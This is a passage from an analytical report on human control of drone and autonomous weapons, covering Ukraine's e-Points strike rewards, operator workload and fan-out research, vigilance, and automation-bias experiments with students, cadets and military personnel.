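Officials change the point values as the war changes. Killing an infantryman earned two points at first, six from October 2024, and then twelve as Russia came to rely on sending soldiers forward in ones, twos and threes. Barker dates that last increase to May 2025, but Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, dates it to September. In March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence began to reward snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation, and added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. In April it set the reward for killing a Russian drone operator at twice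 that for an infantryman.

The latest change came on 4 December 2026. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that air-defence units will earn five times as many points for downing a jet-powered attack drone as for downing a propeller-driven one. The full list of point values is now secret, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The ministry still publishes a ranking of units.

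The scheme is now a large part of how Ukraine fights. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. By November the shop had delivered more than 774,000 items.

### Whether the points change what crews attack

Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who helped devise Ukraine's e-Points scheme, told the BBC in 2025 that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes" (BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*). Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who analyses lessons for a drone regiment, said the scheme was "absolutely" changing which targets soldiers went after, and that this was its purpose (Business Insider interview, reprinted in Low (2026), *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*). Kateryna Stepanenko of the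 Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in the same report that crews now pursue harder targets, including lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front.

Critics also think the points motivate crews, but object to the resulting behaviour. When strikes on armoured vehicles earned far more points than strikes on soldiers, some crews chased vehicles while infantry came dangerously close, according to Shevko. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and some moved drones from quiet sectors to busier ones. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units deliberately attacked vehicles that others had already disabled.

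After officials raised the points for strikes on infantry, Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in a Ukrainian brigade, made the opposite complaint. He argued in early 2026 that the points had fixed crews' attention on soldiers at the front line while Russian drones were attacking Ukrainian supplies well behind it. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* also reports that Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone branch, replied that corps commanders all asked for strikes on infantry and that his force was too small to do more. Infantry made up 39 per cent of the force's targets, compared with a planned 30 per cent.

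Brovdi's answer offers another explanation for this behaviour, which is that crews attack infantry because their commanders order it. Some crews ignore the points. A drone commander told Barker that his men go where they are needed and are "not chasing after points", and a pilot in the same regiment described burning a raft that was worth no points. But the commander also admitted arguing with other units over who had hit a vehicle first.

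The published counts can't show whether raising the reward for a type of target leads crews to strike it more often. In September 2025, Ukraine reported more than 18,000 Russian soldiers hit by drones, twice as many as in October 2024, and the government says it doubled the reward for infantry that same month. But officials raised the reward because Russia was relying more on infantry, so crews would probably have killed more infantry anyway. More units had also joined the scheme. The ministry could test the effect by comparing how each target category's share of strikes changed in the weeks before and after a reward change, since some categories' rewards stayed the same each time.

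The testimony makes it likely that points shift target choice at the margin. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of human control, because choosing a tank over a trench is a different decision from recognising that a target is wrong.

### What the points leave out

In June 2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points. If the drone always hits and the crew is unsure only whether the figure on the screen is an enemy soldier, worth 12 points, an attack gains points on average whenever the crew is more than about 11 per cent sure. If the crew is wrong, it loses one drone, as it would for a miss. Officials do not appear to have announced any deduction for hitting the wrong target. They would have to deduct 95 points for each wrong target hit to make attacks gain points on average only above 90 per cent certainty.

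Points are only one influence on crews' decisions. The law of war also binds them, and most presumably do not want to kill civilians or their own side. The calculation shows only that the scheme itself provides no restraint.

Verification is a limited restraint because a crew that realises it has hit the wrong person has no reason to claim points for the strike. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a legal analysis by Colonel Ronald Alcala of the US Military Academy, suggests that footage submitted for points could help to identify unlawful attacks and serve as evidence in war-crimes trials. This would not cover strikes that crews leave unclaimed.

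Alcala concludes that the programme does not appear to break the law of armed conflict, since it rewards attacks that are already lawful. Britain's military manual is stricter and prohibits rewards for killing or wounding enemies, though it allows them for capturing enemies unharmed. Alcala worries most that the promise of a reward could affect how soldiers interpret an ambiguous situation. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes such a situation from April 2026, when a Russian soldier saw an attack drone at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The drone killed him, and the crew's brigade submitted the videos for points. He may have been panicking or trying to surrender, and the crew had a second or two to tell which.

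An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon would be offered the same reward while being less involved in each attack. The two invented operators from earlier each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. At 12 points for each correct attack, the one who approves everything earns 11,760 points. The more critical operator, who stops 15 wrong attacks and 49 right ones, earns 11,172. Even counting the 64 drones saved, the better supervisor ends up about 500 points behind, enough to buy nearly 400 basic drones.

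The rewards may also affect target-recognition software. Averre reports that Ukraine trains this software on an archive of about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them supplied by DELTA. If much of that footage comes from strikes that crews filmed to earn points, the software will get the most training on the targets that earned the most points. The archive may contain few examples of decisions to hold fire. Crews already earn points for AI-guided strikes, so later operators could be checking recommendations that earlier rewards helped to shape.

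Strike totals can also figure in commanders' careers. In January 2026 President Zelensky made two drone commanders Heroes of Ukraine, the country's highest honour, and Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* reported the awards alongside their units' combined total of more than 42,000 destroyed targets. The totals may not have been the reason for the awards, but an ambitious officer could understandably think they were.

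### The missile crews who cheated

American nuclear missile crews had the opposite kind of incentive. The officers worked in pairs in underground launch centres, usually for 24 hours at a time. Almost nothing ever happened on their shifts, so their superiors judged them by monthly examinations on procedures and codes. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders also used the scores to compare officers, so anyone who hoped for promotion felt they had to score 100.

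In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers, which investigators had discovered while looking into drug possession. It first implicated 34 officers, some of whom had known about the cheating but not taken part. The number under suspicion soon passed 90, close to half of the base's launch officers. After visiting the crews, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said they had cheated to get perfect scores, not merely to pass. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

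The Air Force then made the tests pass or fail and stopped using the scores to decide who got ahead. It also gave crews extra pay and created a service medal for nuclear work. These reforms addressed the cause that James had identified, but a commander can no longer tell from the test results which officers are best.

The Malmstrom case shows how career incentives can ruin a measure of skill. Once nearly everyone there had to report a perfect score, commanders could learn almost nothing from the scores about who knew the codes, and officers who knew of the cheating had reason to keep quiet. The case is not evidence about target judgement, because missile crews carry out orders and do not choose targets.

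A test for supervisors of autonomous weapons could fail in the same way. If one operator tells the next class which of the ten genuine and ten false alerts in the simulated test are false, the test will measure memory instead of judgement. Marking it pass or fail would reduce the temptation to share answers. Drawing new alerts at random for each operator would make leaked answers useless, and the service could still keep detailed scores to decide what operators should practise.

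### Rewarding a decision not to strike

Few armed forces have tried to reward operators for correctly holding fire. In 2010, the NATO-led command in Afghanistan considered a similar idea, recognising "courageous restraint" by soldiers who accepted danger to themselves to avoid harming civilians. Critics, including veterans' groups, feared that soldiers would hesitate when their lives depended on shooting, and no new medal followed.

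The best-known operator to correctly reject an automated warning was little rewarded at the time. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, saw the system report incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. By his own later account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. Rewarding him properly would have meant publicly admitting that the warning system had failed. Any service has a similar reason to keep quiet when an operator correctly rejects a system's output.

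Ukraine's scheme gives crews an incentive for restraint. At the 2025 values, capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, so trying for a surrender earns more on average than killing, even if it succeeds only a little more than one time in ten. But the reward is for taking a prisoner, who is useful in exchanges. A crew that recognises a civilian or a friendly soldier and flies away gets no points.

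The scheme also shows that an army can reward results other than destruction. Units earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Rewarding refusals to strike would be harder, because crews could film civilians they never meant to attack and claim credit for sparing them.

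Autonomous weapons make this easier to prevent because they can record each target they propose, and the US Senate's draft would make such records compulsory. Analysts could then give credit only when the machine had recommended an attack, the operator had stopped it, and later footage showed the operator was right. They would also have to deduct points when a rejected target turned out to be genuine, or a crew could collect rewards by refusing everything.

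## How many systems one person can supervise

A service needs fewer operators if each one supervises more machines. Keeping 100 armed drones constantly in the air would take 250 pilots instead of 1,000 if each pilot supervised four at once. But each drone would then get at most a quarter of its pilot's time on average, and its software would run unwatched for the rest. Planners who set such a ratio are therefore also making a decision about human control, even if they only mean to save posts.

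### The fan-out formula

In research on how people work with robots, the number of machines one person can run at once is called the fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot's performance back up.

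Suppose a drone can run safely on its own for 90 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time (its interaction time). The whole cycle lasts 120 seconds. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time, which here is four. This is the same as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the drone the operator is dealing with while the others run alone.

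One operator could supervise at most four drones, because four turns fill all 120 seconds and leave no time to think about anything else. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three of these drones would keep the operator busy 75 per cent of the time, so by that threshold the limit is two.

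Cummings and Mitchell also include waiting time, which they add to interaction time in the formula's denominator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If each drone waits 30 seconds for attention, the fan-out is 90 divided by 60, plus one, or 2.5.

Better software raises fan-out quickly. A drone that can run alone for 15 minutes and still needs 30 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 31. Each drone gets 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 15 and a half minutes, or about 3 per cent. The same 30 seconds of waiting cuts this fan-out almost in half, to 16, so delays reduce fan-out by a larger proportion as the machines improve.

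The formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If each of four drones needs attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. In combat they will often need it together, since drones searching the same road tend to find the same convoy. Suppose all four propose an attack at once and a proper check takes 30 seconds. If the drones need approval to fire, the last one waits 90 seconds for its check to begin and may lose its target. If the operator can only veto, and the software fires after 30 seconds, three of the four attacks go ahead unchecked.

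Neglect time is also harder to define for a weapon than for a delivery robot. A drone that navigates well for 15 minutes can choose a wrong target in the second minute, and nothing in its flight would show that it needed help. A service that measured neglect time by navigation would overestimate fan-out, because the operator's main job is to supervise the choice of targets.

The formula also does not separate how long a machine can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. A later model does, and in a test it predicted fan-out better than the formula's two most common versions, which overestimated it. The operator's belief depends partly on experience. A new operator who thinks a drone can manage alone for five minutes will check it every five minutes, even if it can manage for only one.

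### Twelve people with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated strike mission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twelve people each supervised four drones that flew planned routes to attack targets on a schedule. Nine were serving officers or belonged to a reserve officer training programme, but none had operated drones in service. After up to two hours of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

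Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. One version showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a coloured timeline. A third also pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each step.

Drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds waiting while the operator dealt with another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The 36 per cent drop was for the version that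 fired by itself.

The people who received recommendations struggled most in the harder session. The advice was supposed to lighten their work but gave them one more thing to attend to, and they lost track of the drones while they kept adjusting the schedule to remove every busy period the computer predicted.

Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the delay is firmer because it draws on all 12 participants. A planner who checks only whether an operator has enough time for each drone accounts for the delay from queueing but misses the larger delay from unnoticed problems.

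These results are better evidence about control than the surveys of drone crews, because the time it takes to notice a problem is part of the time it takes to intervene. But the problems were mostly things like a forgotten target or a drone flying into a threat area. The results measure delay and do not show whether operators vetoed the right attacks.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They worked on OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on Army training grounds. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed their team's swarm from a room with no view of it.

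The commander assigned tasks to the swarm instead of steering the robots. For example, the commander might order the swarm to watch a building, and the software would choose the drones, plan their routes and send replacements when batteries ran low. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

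Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload and 25 or less as underload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) were in overload and none were in underload.

Several conditions favoured this result. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system over the previous four years. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated vehicles. The researchers expected vision to be a main source of load, but an eye tracker did not fit with the headset. They instead estimated visual workload with a model of one person supervising a single large drone. On one of the busiest shifts, the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and the commander got past 100 only after colleagues added 30 simulated ones.

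The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Network failures had kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground, and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated ones. On another day, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible while important visitors watched. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the scores were in overload, compared with about 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. Both commanders found it hard work to pick individual vehicles when they could not leave the choice to the software, and one felt "red lined". Faults and manual work seem to have strained them more than the size of the swarm did.

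One of the commanders also recalled a period when the position data were at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said. This is more worrying for human control than a high workload score, because the commander and the team knew about the delay and kept sending orders.

The single commander also had help from colleagues who swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on orders, and from a team leader who said what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another group in the programme, lists five roles behind one swarm: a commander who planned the mission, a separate operator, an engineer who looked after the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. The armed forces had no specialty for swarm operators at the time, and the group expected the role to fall to several existing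 specialties, including the Army's 15W, whose soldiers trained to fly one drone at a time. A staffing table with one operator for 100 robots would leave out most of these people.

The exercise did not test judgement about targets. The robots' cameras identified enemies and civilians by reading printed markers, which left little doubt about what a robot had found. Adams and colleagues note that a system recognising real objects would make more false identifications, which could add to the commander's workload. The study shows that an expert can keep a very large swarm busy without being overloaded most of the time, but not that the expert would notice a robot that had mistaken a civilian for an enemy. In a two-hour shift with 100 robots, a commander has an average of at most 72 seconds for each.

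### Trials since 2025

Manufacturers and armed forces are now testing control of several drones by one person, using equipment meant for service. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters sent footage to operators on the ground. By June 2026 Thales had begun flight trials of a system designed to let one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one person controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

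The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles in several domains. In January 2026 it opened a competition for software to make this possible, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. On 19 November it announced progress, and an officer involved said the work would cut operators' workload, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish results when the competition ends, but they will be useful for judging human control only if they include the mistakes operators missed as well as the number of vehicles operators handled.

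A week earlier, drones launched from an unmanned ground vehicle struck a target autonomously in a US Army live-fire test in Germany, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). If the Army combined such drones with software like the Pentagon's, one person could be supervising several machines that each carry out attacks by themselves.

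Ukraine already uses group control to deliver cargo at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

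Staggering take-offs can keep an operator from having to fly two drones at once. If the manual part of each flight takes three minutes, the drones need to arrive at least three minutes apart. But the ministry's figure is for deliveries, and staggering relies on the operator deciding when drones arrive. A drone searching for targets cannot keep to a timetable, because the enemy determines when a target appears.

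### Long quiet watches

An operator can also have too little to do. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals from submarines late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more jumps. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it occurs even when people are rested and trying hard.

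Researchers at MIT later ran a four-hour experiment that was closer to a weapon supervisor's job. Participants oversaw a simulated team of unmanned vehicles, whose software made its own, sometimes imperfect, schedules. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half of the time, and their ability to stay focused declined over the four hours. But they mostly reacted faster to events generated by the system as time went on, perhaps because of practice.

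Some participants still did well. The best performers either concentrated very hard or let their minds wander and returned to the screen at intervals. Compared with people in an earlier study with a moderate workload, some did better and some worse. Boredom therefore does not always spoil performance, and forbidding every distraction may not be the best rule. But checking the screen at intervals works only if problems can wait until the next check, so an air-defence operator with seconds to respond has to watch continuously.

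Professionals' attention also drifts. In 2009 the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination, while the autopilot was on and they were absorbed in their laptops.

Giving the operator more machines relieves boredom up to a point. If one drone needs a decision once an hour, ten drones need one every six minutes on average, which may be enough to keep someone alert. But the decisions may not come evenly. A missile battery's crew may have almost nothing to do for a month and then face more tracks in two minutes than anyone could check. No ratio of machines to operators suits both situations, so a service would do better to set the ratio for the attack and relieve boredom in the quiet weeks some other way.

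### Designing the watch

Shorter spells at the console are the most direct remedy. If two operators share a console and swap every half hour, neither watches for longer than Mackworth's participants could watch well. With eight-hour shifts and five shifts a week, a console that needs 4.2 operators would then need 8.4. Most services could not pay for this at every console, but they could for the weapons that allow the least time to intervene. Shifts should also be short. Reaper crews thought they were at their best about three hours into a shift, and one of the OFFSET commanders felt physically tired near the end of longer shifts.

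Operators need practice while they are away from the console to maintain their skills. Airports face a similar problem with X-ray screeners, and insert images of fake weapons into the bag scans to keep them attentive. Putting false tracks on a live weapon display would be dangerous, so off-duty partners could practise on recorded mistakes in a simulator in the next room.

A second person can also share the decisions. On the last OFFSET shift, both commanders directed the swarm and divided the town between them. The one wearing the sensors had no overload scores and felt the work was lighter. The other, whose workload nobody recorded, felt it was heavier, because the two had to talk more and work out whose order had caused what near the boundary. This was a single shift with many technical faults, so it is weak evidence for or against pairs.

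Dividing the work by task may be better than dividing it by area. One person would keep the drones flying and the other would only check targets, much as a Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator. This might help because some participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment became absorbed in their schedules, and a person who only checks targets would have no schedule to manage.

The software can also limit how many attacks are waiting for a decision, so that checking them all properly takes no longer than the warning the operator gets. With 30 seconds' warning and ten-second checks, the limit is three attacks at a time for one operator and six for two who share the checking. A loitering munition could keep circling until the operator was free, but some genuine targets would escape. That risk is too great for a ship under missile attack, so the limit suits weapons that search for targets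 better than weapons that defend people.

The limit on how many systems one person supervises should fall when the operator's information gets worse. If the positions on the screen are half a minute old, the software should block new attack orders rather than leave a busy commander to decide whether the delay is acceptable.

A career field could also qualify operators for a specific number of machines, as pilots qualify for a type of aircraft. An operator would begin with one drone and move up to two, and then four, only after catching enough false targets at each level in a simulator. Staffing would then have to follow the results. If planners had assumed four drones per operator but most operators in a squadron passed only at two, the squadron would need twice as many operators on each shift.

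## Automation bias and what experience does to it

An operator with only one machine to watch can still let a wrong attack through by relying on it too much. Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two errors. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when Patriot crews in 2003 fired at friendly aircraft that their system had labelled as threats. In an omission error, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator used to seeing hazards marked might not look for a bus that has driven into the target area if the software does not mark it. Counting the wrong recommendations an operator rejects does not reveal omission errors, because in those cases the machine made no recommendation.

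### When following the machine is reasonable

Trusting a good system is not bias, but an operator who approves everything it recommends exercises no control. If a program recommends 100 attacks and 10 of the recommendations are wrong, that operator is right 90 per cent of the time but stops none of the wrong attacks.

Suppose the operator studies the picture before seeing the recommendation and judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the operator and the program make mistakes independently, they will disagree about 26 times, on 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 90 right ones. The program is right in more than two-thirds of these disagreements, so an operator who only wanted to be correct as often as possible should always defer to it.

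| What the operator does | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | Right ones accepted (of 90) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Rejects ten at random | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Rejects whenever their own reading disagrees | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Takes a second look at each disagreement | 7 | 88 | 95 |

The operator who stops eight of the ten wrong attacks has the lowest overall score, below one who rejects recommendations at random, so the two shares have to be kept separate. Whether a commander should want such an operator depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting every disputed recommendation prevents 8 wrong attacks and 18 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a missed one. A wrong attack probably does that much harm with a loitering munition over a town, but not with a gun defending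 a ship.

The last row assumes that an operator's second look settles 23 of the 26 disagreements correctly. This operator does better than the program alone, but needs time for the second look and an independent reading to compare with the program's. Operators who defer to the program after checking the picture and considering its record are using judgement, unlike those who defer without looking, even if both approve the same attacks. If a blurred image misleads both the operator and the program, their mistakes are no longer independent and the operator will catch fewer of the program's.

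### Experiments with a monitoring aid

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA on work she did with Kathleen Mosier and others in the 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for a little over an hour, keeping a symbol on a moving target, watching gauges and pressing buttons at points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the instruments never did.

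The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although instruments on the same screen contradicted the directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the others. As in the invented example, this happened even though they were worse at catching the machine's errors.

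Students with the aid estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, but they relied on it anyway. Telling operators that a system is fallible may therefore do little to protect them. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

These experiments are no longer useful evidence of how soldiers treat advice from AI. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with minutes of practice, and the aid announced simple events such as a gauge entering its red zone. But the experiments are still important evidence on omission errors, because the main recent experiments with military participants tested only advice that people could accept or refuse.

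### Experts make both errors

The standard review of the older research gives little support to the idea that operators grow out of automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both automation bias and complacency, meaning too little checking of automation, in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias. People became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, so even a senior operator is at risk when there are too many machines to watch.

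Experience may change which errors people make. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a computer gave them a wrong suggestion, but the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. Researchers have also found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. One plausible explanation is that practice at a task helps people recognise bad advice, while people who work for years with automation that rarely fails learn to stop looking for problems themselves. If so, a long career could make an operator better at rejecting a wrong target but worse at noticing a bus that the system failed to mark.

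General knowledge of AI differs from practice at the task. To test the effect of that knowledge, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

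People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a modest background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who have learned what AI can do but not yet where it fails. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make recruits rely on it more than no training would.

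The curve is weaker evidence about control than it looks, because it compares different people instead of following the same people as they learn. It also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. A low rate can therefore mean good judgement or stubbornness. Another result does suggest better judgement among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

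The participants were also unskilled at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

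### Soldiers and AI advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched in 8 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice and civilians in 18 per cent.

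Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and infer that whatever protected the cadets from bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The published counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of those rounds, or about 519, came with AI advice. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If a cadet was right and the AI agreed, the cadet had nothing to change but would count as having rejected right advice. Since cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, many of the supposed refusals were probably of this kind. The experiment is fairly good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but poor evidence on how often they refuse right advice.

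It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their training may be the reason, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The difference could also reflect timing, since the civilians took the test in 2022, before AI tools were in wide use, or self-selection, since 55 per cent of the invited cadets did not complete the survey. A background in AI had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice, which is some reason to doubt that a general course on AI would help.

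Cadets did pay attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the advice was wrong equally often in both cases. In service, it would help only if the test results that operators receive apply to the current version of the software.

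Serving personnel were more suspicious of AI in a larger study. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated this difference and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

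The comparison is between a program and a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether participants' decisions were correct. Suppose participants approve 70 per cent of an analyst's proposals and 60 per cent of a program's. By this measure they are averse to the program, but they may still be approving most of its mistakes. More detail made participants more willing to approve, which improves control only if the extra approvals are of valid targets.

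These results contrast sharply with press reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies suspected militants in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the Israeli experiments, wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. Kahn and her co-authors think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, training individual operators would not have changed much, because the operators were applying a rule their superiors had set.

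*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by the Australian team of Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments from 2024 in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes, where people were confident in what they saw. This fits the idea that people resist a machine when they can clearly interpret the scene themselves. Labels may have more influence in ambiguous scenes, where operators most need help and are least able to check it.

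Participants in these experiments could not kill anyone by choosing wrongly. Real stakes might make operators more careful, as the Israeli participants were when collateral damage was high, but they might also frighten a crew into accepting whatever the machine recommends. Cadets are also future officers, unlike most of the Army's drone operators, and Kahn and her co-authors recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and people later in their careers.

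### Training that includes failures

Skitka's group also tested simple remedies on 144 students, who did the same simulated flying task alone or in pairs. Each student received one of three kinds of training.

| What the training told students | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
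| They must check, because people tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Neither an order to check nor the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive made a reliable difference on its own. No remedy reduced omission errors. Training can make the bias smaller, but the students who had learned about the errors still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent bias. The students began the task soon after the training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last through a posting of several years.

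A service can also let trainees experience failures instead of only hearing about them. In 2008, Manzey and two colleagues tested this with 24 people running a simulated process-control system, and those who had met rare failures of the decision aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The sample is small, but a career field could repeat this remedy more easily than any other, by adding new failures to simulator sessions every month. Instructors would need to keep the failures rare, because if half of all simulated recommendations are wrong, operators may learn to refuse good ones in service.

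Operators need separate exercises for omission errors. Exercises that only insert false targets teach them to question what the software marks, but not to look for what it misses. Some exercises should therefore contain a civilian vehicle or an incoming missile that the software leaves unmarked.

Feedback on real decisions should also help, though none of these experiments compared operators who received it with operators who did not. In service, feedback is likely to be uneven, because investigators may examine an attack that went wrong but hardly anyone examines one that an operator refused. An operator who refuses too much may therefore never find out. Feedback also depends on how long operators stay in a post. If an inquiry takes 18 months and the crew has moved to other posts after 12, the people who most need the findings may never see them.

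### Accountability, time and crews

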